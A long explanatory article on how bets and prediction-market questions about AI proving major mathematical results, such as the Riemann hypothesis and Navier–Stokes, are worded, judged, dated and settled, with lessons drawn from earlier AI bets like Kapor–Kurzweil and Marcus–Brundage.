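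The computing has become 169 times cheaper, but a success is only about five times cheaper, and its cost cannot fall below $50,000 unless the system succeeds more often or the checks cost less. A reader called Mira made this point in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, and expected the price of work that someone has checked and approved to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Lean lowers the cost of checking by replacing most of the expert's reading, although a bet on quality still needs human readers. In *Eureka*'s runs, checking by Lean took 9% of the time and generating text with the model took 86%.

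#### Nominal, adjusted and human-relative caps

Adjusting Besiroglu's cap for inflation would make little difference. If the price of computing falls 13-fold a year, a cap that rose by 3% a year for five years would let a result qualify only about three weeks sooner than a fixed cap would.

The fall in computing prices is far more important. If it continued at 13-fold a year for all five years of the bet, $100,000 in March 2030 would buy what cost $37 billion in March 2025. This doesn't show whether AI would be able to write such a paper, since a level of performance that no system has reached has no price. But once AI can write one at any realistic price, the cap will probably not delay Besiroglu by more than two or three years.

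Lowering the cap as computing gets cheaper would close what a sceptic might see as a loophole, but it would also change what the bet is about. If the question is whether AI can do a mathematician's work for a mathematician's price, cheaper computing is one of the main ways the answer could become yes, and the believer is right to count on it. A falling cap makes sense only for people who want to bet on how much computing the task requires, and they would do better to limit the number of arithmetic operations.

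A cap set relative to human costs, such as Litt's "comparable to human experts", fits the question most closely. But the judge would have to choose between estimates of the human cost as far apart as $75,000 and $1 million. That cost will also fall if mathematicians use AI to write papers faster, so an AI could fail the test because AI had made human work cheaper. A fixed sum in nominal dollars is cruder, but both sides can calculate with it.

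The bettors should also agree on which date's prices to use. Suppose an AI writes a suitable paper in June 2028 for $5 million. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same paper would cost about $56,000 by March 2030, and the believer might want to claim the win at that price. If the bet concerns what AI can do by the deadline, the believer should have to show it with another run at the later price, because the trend may not hold for research.

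### Results without a published cost

All of this depends on someone disclosing the cost. In a 2026 lecture that Epoch AI quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability had not come from controlled conditions. Among other problems, developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. Adamczewski made a similar complaint about the unit distance disproof, the Jacobian counterexample and OpenAI's August results.

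OpenAI at least gave a figure for the successful work behind the August results. There seems to be no published figure of any kind for the unit distance proof, the Jacobian counterexample, the Navier–Stokes proof or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some of these are among the most likely subjects for a bet.

A resolver can sometimes make a rough estimate of the cost. Claude's work on AES produced a billion output tokens for about $100,000. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. If a line is about 15 tokens long and Claude wrote each line once, the proof took 255 million tokens, which would cost about $25,000 at the same rate. Claude surely discarded a good deal of what it wrote, and if it kept one line in four, the cost would be just over $100,000. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because the model's price and the amount of discarded work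 are unknown, and a program may have generated some of the code. The estimate also excludes Alpöge's six weeks of work.

An estimate this loose can show that a result cost far less than a cap of $10 million, but it cannot settle a bet with a cap of $100,000. The bettors should therefore agree in advance on what happens if the developer publishes no figure. If a missing figure counts as over the cap, the sceptic may win only because a company kept its accounts private, while counting it as under may let the believer win with a result that exceeded the cap. A fairer default is to wait until a public model solves a new problem of similar difficulty and somebody publishes the full cost, which should not take long at recent rates of progress.

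## Who decides the outcome, and when

Someone has to make a ruling when a developer publishes no cost figure, or when a theorem fits the terms on one reading but not on another. The choice of resolver affects both who wins and how long the winner waits. A bet that relied on proof checkers could have paid out within a day of Alpöge releasing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A bet on the $1 million prize for the same theorem cannot pay the believer before December 2028 unless the institute behind the prize changes its rules.

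### Types of resolver

| Resolver | Speed | Conflicts of interest | If it disappears or changes its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the bettors | Days | Wins or loses money by the ruling | The other bettor has no judge |
| Neutral expert | Days to weeks | May know a bettor, or have a public position on AI | The bet stalls unless the terms name a substitute |
| Panel | Weeks | Members may share an employer or a taste | The rest can continue if the terms set a quorum |
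| Outside institution | Days for a contest, years for a major prize | Protects its own reputation and ignores the bet | Its new rules apply unless the bettors fixed the old ones |
| Exchange's staff | Hours to weeks | Want to keep traders and avoid trouble with regulators | Traders depend on the exchange's rulebook |
| Vote of token holders | Days, or longer in a dispute | Voters may have money on the outcome | Earlier decisions may not bind later voters |
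| Program | Minutes to hours | Its developers may have a stake | Anyone with a copy can still run it |

A bettor who also acts as judge knows what both sides meant, and Litt's early concession shows that such a judge can rule against their own interest, but few people would risk a large sum on the judge doing so. On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually judges it, and some promise not to trade on their own questions. The creator of *For which of the Millennium Prize Problems will the Million Dollars be taken?* makes this promise because some outcomes may call for personal judgment.

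Neutral experts avoid this conflict, but they may not stay neutral or available for the length of a long bet. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert has a 5% chance each year of becoming unsuitable through illness, loss of interest or a job at an AI company. Over five years, the chance is about 23%. If the terms name two substitutes with the same risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that all three become unsuitable is about 1%.

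Exchange staff rule on many more questions than any expert could, and two exchanges can rule differently on the same event. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, both sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* describes their questions on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl. Cardi B danced on stage and seemed to mouth the lyrics. Under Kalshi's terms, singing and dancing counted as a performance, but dancing in the background did not. Kalshi's staff used a rule that let them settle at the last traded price, 26 cents for YES and 74 cents for NO, while Polymarket paid the full $1 for YES. One trader complained to the US regulator and asked for $3,700.

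Polymarket sends disputes to a vote by holders of a token called UMA. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* collects the unwritten precedents that voters have tended to follow, and warns that their interpretations may change. A market's written terms take priority over these precedents, but someone who buys a contract that runs until 2030 cannot know which precedents voters will follow then. Polymarket can also be slow to settle. The Defiant reported that its market on whether Donald Trump would establish a US Bitcoin reserve stayed open after Trump had signed the order and other platforms had paid out. Traders were waiting on about $10.5 million, and the price of YES fell to 32%.

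Programs are faster than any of these, but they can only settle a bet on a formal statement. A program has no money at stake, though it can still matter who wrote it. Claude wrote con-leche, one of the programs that accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Independent checkers also accepted the proof, so there is no reason to doubt the result. But a bettor who distrusts an AI company should insist on at least one checker that the company's models did not write.

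### The Clay Mathematics Institute

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and P versus NP, so it is the obvious institution to name in a bet on one of them. However, the process in its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) takes years.

Nobody can submit a solution to the institute. The solution must appear in a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. The institute judges acceptance by evidence such as independent articles, conferences and awards. If it then decides that the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, who report within "a reasonable time".

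The institute alone interprets the rules, and it can change them. It may award no prize if it cannot decide whether a solution is correct or who deserves the credit. It does not explain its decisions to the people whose work it evaluates, and it normally keeps its deliberations private for 50 years, so a bettor who loses because there was no award may never learn why.

The current rules date from September 26, 2018, and replaced all earlier versions. The institute could replace them again, so a bet on the prize should state whether an award under later rules counts. The institute can already relax its conditions on where a solution appears if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. The rules contain no similar exception to the two-year wait, and they do not mention formal proofs.

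The institute has made two public statements about this year's results. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI announced its proof, said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's own process "deliberately unhurried". Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on December 4, described the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis as "a moment of enormous historic significance". In the update, the institute acknowledged that it wrote its rules when formal verification was far less developed, but it upheld the principles behind them, which concern correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects the path from the announcement to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. It did not say whether or when it would pay the prize, and it announced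 no change to the rules.

### "Proved", "machine-checked" and "prize awarded"

Suppose three pairs of people had each bet on what would happen to the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. The status of each bet on December 5 would depend on its wording.

| Wording | Who decides | Position on December 5, 2026 | How the wording can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Machine-checked" | Named proof checkers | The believer has won | The formal statement may differ from the theorem |
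| "Proved" | A named judge | The believer has won, unless the terms also require experts to understand the proof | The two sides may mean different things by the word |
| "Prize awarded" | The Clay Mathematics Institute | The sceptic will win unless the institute changes its rules within four weeks | There may be no award for a correct proof |

The sceptic in the second bet could quote the institute's December statement, in which it looks forward to "the struggle to establish a rigorous human understanding" of the hypothesis. The believer could quote the Lean and Mathlib communities, who wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The believer has the better case, because understanding a theorem is different from knowing it is true. Anyone who wants to bet on understanding should say so in the terms.

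An award is the hardest of the three events to fake, but it provides little evidence of what AI could do at a given date. For an award by the end of 2029, a journal would have to publish the proof by the end of 2027, or earlier if the committee needs several months. The bettors' money would stay tied up for three years after the mathematics was finished.

Prediction markets differ on whether a refused prize counts. Grigori Perelman refused the money for solving the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem for which the institute has awarded the prize. Manifold's question is whether anyone will take the million dollars, so a refusal means NO. Kalshi's terms, as given in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, count a declined prize as YES. The difference could matter for Navier–Stokes. According to The Dreamers, OpenAI has said it will not claim that prize, but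 the institute's rules do not require anyone to claim it.

### Market questions on the Millennium problems

Forecasters did not expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Zvi reports that Metaculus's forecast was around 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Many forecasters do not keep their forecasts current, so Zvi thinks they really expected a proof somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near as early as 2026.

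Metaculus had no single forecast for the Riemann hypothesis, however. In July 2025, a list beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) gave April 2044, from 65 forecasters. That November, a list beside *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) gave December 2059, from a question that covered all six open problems and had 21 forecasters. Different wording, different forecasters or stale predictions could explain the 15-year gap. The second list also gave September 2072 for P versus NP. The main question on that page gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next Millennium problem.

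Manifold's traders were closer. In June 2026 they gave a 42% chance that an AI program would resolve the Riemann hypothesis before 2035, according to Coinrithm, but they thought a proof within the year very unlikely. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3% in March, and one trader put the chance for the year below 1 in 100,000. That trader was right about OpenAI, which did not produce the first proof, but might have given a similar answer about Anthropic.

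The proof changed the betting odds on another problem, P versus NP. Zvi quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance, as saying that the odds of someone resolving it before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on real-money markets within about a week. Kalshi's market also put the chance of a resolution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 at 16%. Zvi thought 16% was too high and called the jump an overreaction, but also thought the earlier odds had been too low.

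Some prices are hard to reconcile with the terms. In June 2026, Kalshi contracts displayed by Solflare implied a 13% chance of another Millennium Prize before 2028. None of the six remaining problems had an accepted solution, and the institute's waiting period would have delayed a prize for one published that month until June 2028. Buyers were either betting that the institute would waive the waiting period or confusing an award with a solution. A price can also stay wrong for a long time when there are few traders.

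Polymarket tried to avoid this delay in a question it ran for 2025. According to Struct, which tracks such markets, the question would resolve YES if the institute announced an award "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved" by December 31. It had 228 traders and about $50,000 in volume, and Orrery's *Resolution Risk* records that it resolved NO. The same wording would have been harder to apply a year later. Holders of YES could have pointed to the institute's own words, "apparently been settled" for Navier–Stokes and "found and formally verified" for Riemann, while holders of NO could have replied that the institute was describing other people's announcements.

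#### Terms that could cause a dispute

No public dispute over the Riemann questions seems to have arisen in the two weeks since the announcement. But the 2026 results make some terms in several questions hard to apply.

Kalshi's terms on the next prize require "a positive proof as originally stated, not a counterexample or disproof". OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, which one could call a disproof of the claim that they always stay smooth. The institute's rules accept an answer in either direction for Navier–Stokes and for P versus NP. If the institute awarded the prize for OpenAI's result, the first sentence of Kalshi's terms would favour YES, but the later exclusion of counterexamples and disproofs might favour NO. Kalshi's *Rules Summary* states that the summary beside a market omits part of the rules, so traders should look for an answer in the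 full text.

Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* lists both the Jacobian conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026, but the terms use the phrase "a valid proof" and do not mention counterexamples. A collaboration counts only if the AI did more than 90% of the work. Alpöge chose the direction of the Riemann proof and Claude did most of the work after that, but no one has a way to express that split as a percentage.

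The Manifold question about OpenAI contradicts itself. It requires the first valid proof, but under a later paragraph, releasing any document that "claims to prove" the hypothesis is enough if nobody has released a valid proof before. Read literally, that paragraph would let traders who bet on OpenAI win with a mistaken proof. The terms are clearer about the case that actually occurred. If another organisation publishes a valid proof first, the answer is NO.

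Questions that depend on journal publication may resolve misleadingly. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires peer review and publication in a prestigious journal. If refereeing runs past the question's deadline, "No proof" could win even if the proof appeared in 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) covers a Millennium problem and requires both that the AI work independently and that the result appear in a peer-reviewed paper. Acceptance by the Clay Mathematics Institute or a Lean certificate would not satisfy it.

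Bets also need a rule for partial solutions. The Yang–Mills problem asks for a mathematical construction of a theory from particle physics and a proof that it has a "mass gap", a minimum energy above the vacuum. MathWorld reports that a group assessing a Lean submission in 2026 found a valid construction, but the mass gap remains open. Kalshi excludes partial solutions, and the creator of the 129-conjecture question now requires a solution to all parts of a problem or to its strongest version.

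### Which date counts

A result has several dates, and even the people who produced it may give inconsistent ones. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes on August 28 and had a solution within 88 hours. Work that took the full 88 hours would have finished in August only if it began before 8 a.m. on the 28th. But Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) cites OpenAI as saying the effort began on September 1. A bet on whether an AI would discover a solution by the end of August could depend on which account the judge believed. Both articles date OpenAI's announcement to September 8.

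The dates are clearer for the Riemann proof. Its published timeline ends on November 16, Alpöge released the proof on November 20, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on November 21. The winner of a bet with a deadline that week would have depended on whether the bet required discovery, announcement or verification.

The announcement date is usually the best one to use, because outsiders can check it. The bettors should require the announcement to include enough detail for somebody to test the result, since a company could otherwise meet a deadline with a press release. Manifold's *Will the first valid proofs of the Collatz Conjecture and the Riemann Hypothesis* also requires academics to be substantially aware of a proof, so leaving it on a public webserver is not enough. This stops someone from hiding a proof online and revealing it later, but nobody can say exactly when awareness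 becomes substantial. A post in a named public archive gives a definite time.

Bettors should name a time zone too. The Clay Mathematics Institute's page on Navier–Stokes is dated September 11, but in December the institute said it had released that statement on September 10. A day's difference rarely matters, but it would in a bet on the institute responding by September 10.

#### Time to check a result

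A bet can require the announcement to come before the deadline and leave a grace period for verification. In the 129-conjecture question, for example, the posting date determines the year, and the market stays open for a significant time so that mathematicians can object. The OpenAI question also allows its deadline to move while it is uncertain whether a published proof is valid.

Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* had a deadline at the end of 2025 but left the Clay Mathematics Institute to decide whether a proof was valid. A proof posted that December could not have met the institute's conditions before the end of 2027. The creator would have had to keep the market open for two years or reject a proof that might be correct. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* instead uses the date of a qualifying peer-reviewed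 paper. A proof from 2026 that a journal published in 2030 would count toward the 2030–2049 range, so traders who chose 2025–2029 would lose.

A grace period needs a final date. In 2025 David Budden claimed to have a Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes problem and bet on it with Marcus Hutter and Isaac King. Traders could then bet on the claim's fate in Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, which listed possible failures in advance, including a formal statement of the wrong problem and a bug in Lean itself. The market would extend if the proof was "still under serious review". That is sensible for a while, but without a final date a determined author could keep submitting repairs. A grace period of thirty days is enough for a complete Lean proof of an agreed statement, even a very long one. For a paper without formal proof, a year with one possible extension seems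 reasonable.

#### Settling before the deadline

A believer can win as soon as the event happens, but a sceptic usually has to wait until the deadline. The terms should therefore let the believer collect early. They can also allow a partial settlement if the outcome becomes likely but not certain.

If the believer has staked $250 and the sceptic $750, and both now think the event is 90% likely, the believer's position is worth 0.9 × $750 − 0.1 × $250, or $650. The sceptic could pay $650 now to end the bet, and on average neither would gain or lose by settling early. Litt was more generous, since he accepted a full loss before the terms had been met.

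An early settlement binds only the people who agree to it. In a market with many traders, one prominent participant's concession is evidence about the outcome but should not decide it.

### Cancelling or changing the bet

Sometimes nobody can apply the criteria because an institution has closed, a benchmark has gone offline or a term has turned out to have no clear meaning. The usual remedy is to cancel the bet and return the stakes, which helps whichever side was losing. In the example above, the believer would lose a position worth $650, so the sceptic would have a reason to argue that the criteria had failed.

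Manifold's question about the million dollars resolves NO for all the remaining problems if the Clay Mathematics Institute ceases to exist and leaves no money for later awards. That rule fits a question about who takes the money, but it would be a poor one for a bet on mathematics, because someone who bet YES could lose over a foundation's finances. Kalshi's method of paying the last traded price preserves more of each side's position, but it needs an active market, and traders who expect such a ruling may try to push the price beforehand. Private bettors can name a substitute resolver and cancel the bet only if the substitute also finds the terms impossible to apply.

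Cancellation makes more sense when a question compares two events. The Collatz and Riemann question asks whether valid proofs of both conjectures will appear within 12 months of each other before 2050. The Riemann proof has been public since November 20, 2026, so a Collatz proof must appear by about November 20, 2027 to meet that condition. If the only proof had appeared in June 2049, the question would have closed before the 12 months were up, so it would have been cancelled under its terms.

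Changes to the terms are more contentious, because people have already bet money. In March 2026 the creator of the 129-conjecture question added the rule about problems with several parts, and a clause saying that a proof depending on human-written work less than three months old might count as a collaboration. That clause could turn a YES into a NO, and people who had already bought YES had not agreed to it. It may not affect the Riemann proof, because the six-week-old OpenAI result that starts the proof's timeline was produced by an AI.

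Other changes fix an omission. The creator of the OpenAI question had allowed a proof that the Riemann hypothesis was true or undecidable. When a trader asked whether a disproof would also count, the creator answered "ah yeah I'll accept that too". In Manifold's *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?*, the creator explained that an AI's proof would not count if a human had resolved the problem first, and promised to follow "the spirit of the question" in unclear cases. Both answers probably matched what most traders expected, but the first added a way for the question to resolve YES.

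In a private bet, both sides should have to agree in writing to any change to the terms. If they disagree about what an existing term means, the resolver can explain it, but should do so before anyone knows how the explanation will affect the result. A market creator cannot get every trader's consent, so the fairest method is to leave the old question unchanged and open a new one with better terms.

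### Inside knowledge

The Riemann proof was finished four days before the public heard of it, and people close to the work would have known for longer that it was going well. If one of them had offered a bet during those weeks, the offer would have been evidence about their progress.

Zvi describes a case in which Claude missed this. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. When it later reviewed the mistake, it said its largest error was not treating the question itself as evidence that a proof might already exist.

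The size of the correction depends on how much more likely someone is to ask when a proof exists. Suppose Claude's 0.05% was right before anyone asked, and people are 100 times as likely to ask about such a short period if they have heard of a proof. The odds then rise from about 1:2,000 to 100:2,000, or a probability of about 5%. If they are 1,000 times as likely to ask, the probability is about 33%. Anyone offered an unusually specific bet with a deadline a few weeks away should make a similar adjustment before accepting.

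Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading on the next Millennium Prize. It also bars employees of the organisations it uses to verify the outcome, such as the American Mathematical Society and the Institute for Advanced Study. An Institute mathematician cannot trade even if they know nothing of any new proof. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among those organisations, so their employees can trade if they have no inside information. The terms of the Manifold questions on OpenAI and the 129 conjectures contain no such bans.

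Kalshi has enforced its rule in other markets. Fortune (2026) reports that an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast traded about $4,000 on questions about his videos with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi suspended the editor for two years, fined the editor $20,000 and reported the case to federal regulators. According to Intelligibberish's *Prediction Markets Have an Insider Trading Problem* (2026), the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission issued an advisory on February 25, 2026 explaining that existing law covers insider trading on these markets.

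Employers can go further. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a report that OpenAI dismissed someone for using its confidential information on prediction markets. The company's policy forbids using such information "for personal gain", which would presumably cover private bets too. But when Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and others, it found that few had specific rules on prediction markets.

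People outside the companies can also have inside knowledge. Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems with Alpöge before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of misconduct, in what Axios describes as a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research. Whoever was right, coauthors and friends of both groups could have known that a result was close, as could referees and the experts whom companies ask to check proofs. Litt was one of those experts for the unit distance result while he was both a bettor and the judge.

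A private bet can require each side to state, on the day they sign, whether they work for or advise an AI developer and whether they know of any relevant unpublished result. Anyone who answers falsely would forfeit their stake. Someone who cannot answer without breaking a confidence should decline to bet. But if that person usually accepts such bets, declining would also suggest that they know something, so employees of AI developers would do better never to bet on their employer's work.

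The bettors can also agree to cancel the bet if the event becomes public within 60 days of signing. This rule would have covered both the Riemann proof, whose published timeline begins 45 days before its announcement, and the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced 11 days after the earlier of the two reported starting dates. But it would also cancel an honest bettor's quick win, and it would not protect against someone who knows that a laboratory has a much stronger model it plans to keep private for a year. In that case, the other bettor has to rely on the signed declaration.

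## How bets on other AI capabilities were worded and settled

Most bets on research mathematics are recent, but people have bet on other AI abilities for longer. Those older bets show how well terms that once looked sensible held up as AI improved.

### The Turing test by 2029

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. Judges exchange typed messages with a computer and with people, and try to tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil staked $20,000, apparently at even odds (*Bet 1*, 2002). The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

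*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules because Turing did not specify how long the conversations should last or how skilled the judges should be. Each bettor chooses one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge chats with the computer and each foil for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the foils.

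The length of the interviews has probably been the bet's most useful term so far. In 2014 contest organisers announced that a chatbot had passed the Turing test in five-minute chats, but Kurzweil did not claim to have won the bet.

The rules require at least three trials per session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. If a computer has a 30% chance of passing each trial independently, it has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three and a 3% chance of passing all three.

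Another outdated term requires the judges and foils to be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even externally. In 2002 this would have excluded someone with a brain implant or a computer beside them. Read literally, it might now exclude anyone who regularly thinks things through with a chatbot. Kapor and Kurzweil can fix this by agreement, as they can any rule that turns out to be inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent. If either is unavailable, the committee can make the change.

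The bet is still open. At one point, 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The two men wanted to know when a machine would have human-level intelligence, but the test measures how well a machine imitates a human. A computer that can prove theorems beyond any human would have to hide that ability from the judges to pass.

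### Any two events out of seven

In April 2022 a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30%. Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, and Besiroglu, who later bet against Litt, replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They offered to bet that no more than one of seven events would happen, either by January 1, 2026, at even odds or by January 1, 2030, at 3 to 1 in their favour. Barnett later reviewed the seven events and found fault with almost all of them.

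| Event | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing scores 25%, and models were already improving quickly |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of school contest problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
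| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold may be easier to win than Christiano had suggested |
| A training run using over 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of computing | The existing trend would get there in time |
| A robot that reliably handles dishes at close to human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving system | The distance is not very long, since most people drive further in a lifetime |

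Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 bet, with $500 staked on each side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, staking $1,500 against $500. At those odds, Helm-Burger could expect to profit only if he thought it more than 75% likely that at least two events would happen by 2030. As one reader objected, someone who believed the original claim of "over 30%" had no particular reason to accept such odds, so the bet barely tested what the two sides disagreed about.

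The number of events required affected the outcome most. If each of the seven had only a 25% chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be 1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or about 56%. The bet also depended on whichever two events were easiest, so one badly chosen benchmark could greatly affect the result. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and downloaded the problems only after a Google model had done surprisingly well on them. Some were simple enough for an ordinary calculator website to solve.

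Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, although nobody had shown that two events had happened. GPT-4 averaged above 80% on MMLU, for example, but the terms required more than 80% on every subject. A reader also suggested that a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer would meet the $1 billion condition. Barnett could point out that the terms counted the cost of a single training run, but he was considering conceding early to avoid "years of people declaring victory early".

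The concessions did not settle the wider argument. Barnett's median date for AI radically transforming human life moved from about 2070 to 2047, still far beyond the three to seven years in the original post. Barnett said this was because doing well on benchmarks is very different from reshaping the economy.

### An economist who grades the AI himself

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT a D on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm. He then bet Barnett $500 at even odds that AI would not master his exams. Under the terms in Caplan's *AI Bet!*, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan grades its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five.

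Caplan, like Litt, was both a bettor and the judge. But Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who may exclude an exam if it was flawed or Caplan graded it unfairly, but cannot change a grade. The most recent earlier midterm replaces the excluded one, which could help Barnett, because an old exam and its answers are more likely to be in an AI's training data. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is canceled and Caplan returns Barnett's money.

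Barnett paid the $500 in advance. If the AI succeeds, Caplan "owes" Barnett $500, but the terms do not specify whether he must also return the prepayment. Presumably he must, since otherwise Barnett could only get his own $500 back.

Letting Caplan grade the exams has caused no visible trouble. Three months into the bet, he gave GPT-4 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, the fourth-highest score in the class (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). Barnett had graded GPT-4 separately and also given it an A (*GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*). Caplan wondered whether the model had seen his blog post about the exam, though friends assured him that it had not. He later gave it a new exam, and it scored 74 out of 90 (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

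The rule requiring As on five out of six exams had looked safe for Caplan, who had expected AI to get an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each grade were a coin toss, the chance of at least five As would be 7 in 64, or about 11%. After GPT-4's first A, he put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, "via luck". That estimate is roughly right if the AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, because it would then have an 89% chance of getting at least five.

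Unlike Litt, Caplan declined to concede, and he was entitled to wait. But he accepted that he had been wrong about the technology. He had believed that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise and underdeliver, and he now called this software an exception. As one of his readers pointed out, exam grades are weak evidence that the software will deliver on its promises, because passing exams has little economic value.

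Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a later bet, in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI's effects are dramatic enough by the end of 2044. One condition concerns a fourfold rise in world output. Caplan again decides the outcome, but he judges whether it is "plausible" that a condition was true, which gives him much more discretion than a marking scheme does.

### Eight tasks out of ten by the end of 2027

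Gary Marcus, a scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a broader test in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Both promised to donate their stakes whatever happens, so the outcome only determines who picks the charities.

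Seven of the tasks are:

- following the plot of a new film;
- answering questions about a new novel;
- writing short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
- learning a new video game within hours;
- writing legal briefs without invented cases;
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code;
- turning written mathematical proofs into formal ones.

The other three tasks are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. The AI must succeed at eight tasks, so it needs at least one of these three even if it completes the other seven. Each of the three has the same problem as "*Annals*-quality", and the judges would also need to decide what counts as science. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so Brundage would have to argue that a proof such as that of the Riemann hypothesis is a scientific discovery.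 The terms also require "little or no human involvement", but Alpöge chose the direction of that proof.

The formalization task has already been revised. It originally covered "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature", and Litt raised concerns about how it was set up. The revised version uses 20 papers from different fields and counts only 20 out of 20 as success. The papers' proofs must rely on results already in formal libraries, or on results that someone can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages. The page limit is still to be announced. The revision makes each paper easier to formalize, but the pass mark is very strict, since an AI that formalizes each paper with 95% probability would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

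A panel that both men accept will settle the bet, which may take months. The judges should ask whether each task is feasible with modest resources, and the terms suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They can count a task even if nobody has built a system to do it. This is fair to Brundage, since companies may not care about writing obituaries, but the judges must then estimate what an untested system could do.

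Forecasters may disagree with the bettors about AI's progress. In September, Marcus (2026) put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero" in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that he had earlier predicted no single system would solve more than four by the end of 2025. Early in the bet, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasts listed on the same page gave AI a 99% chance of answering questions reliably about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of formalizing arbitrary proofs by then. Those forecasts allow two more years than the bet, which accounts for some of the difference, but people can also think most of the tasks are achievable and still expect Brundage to lose.

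### When a named test disappears or becomes too easy

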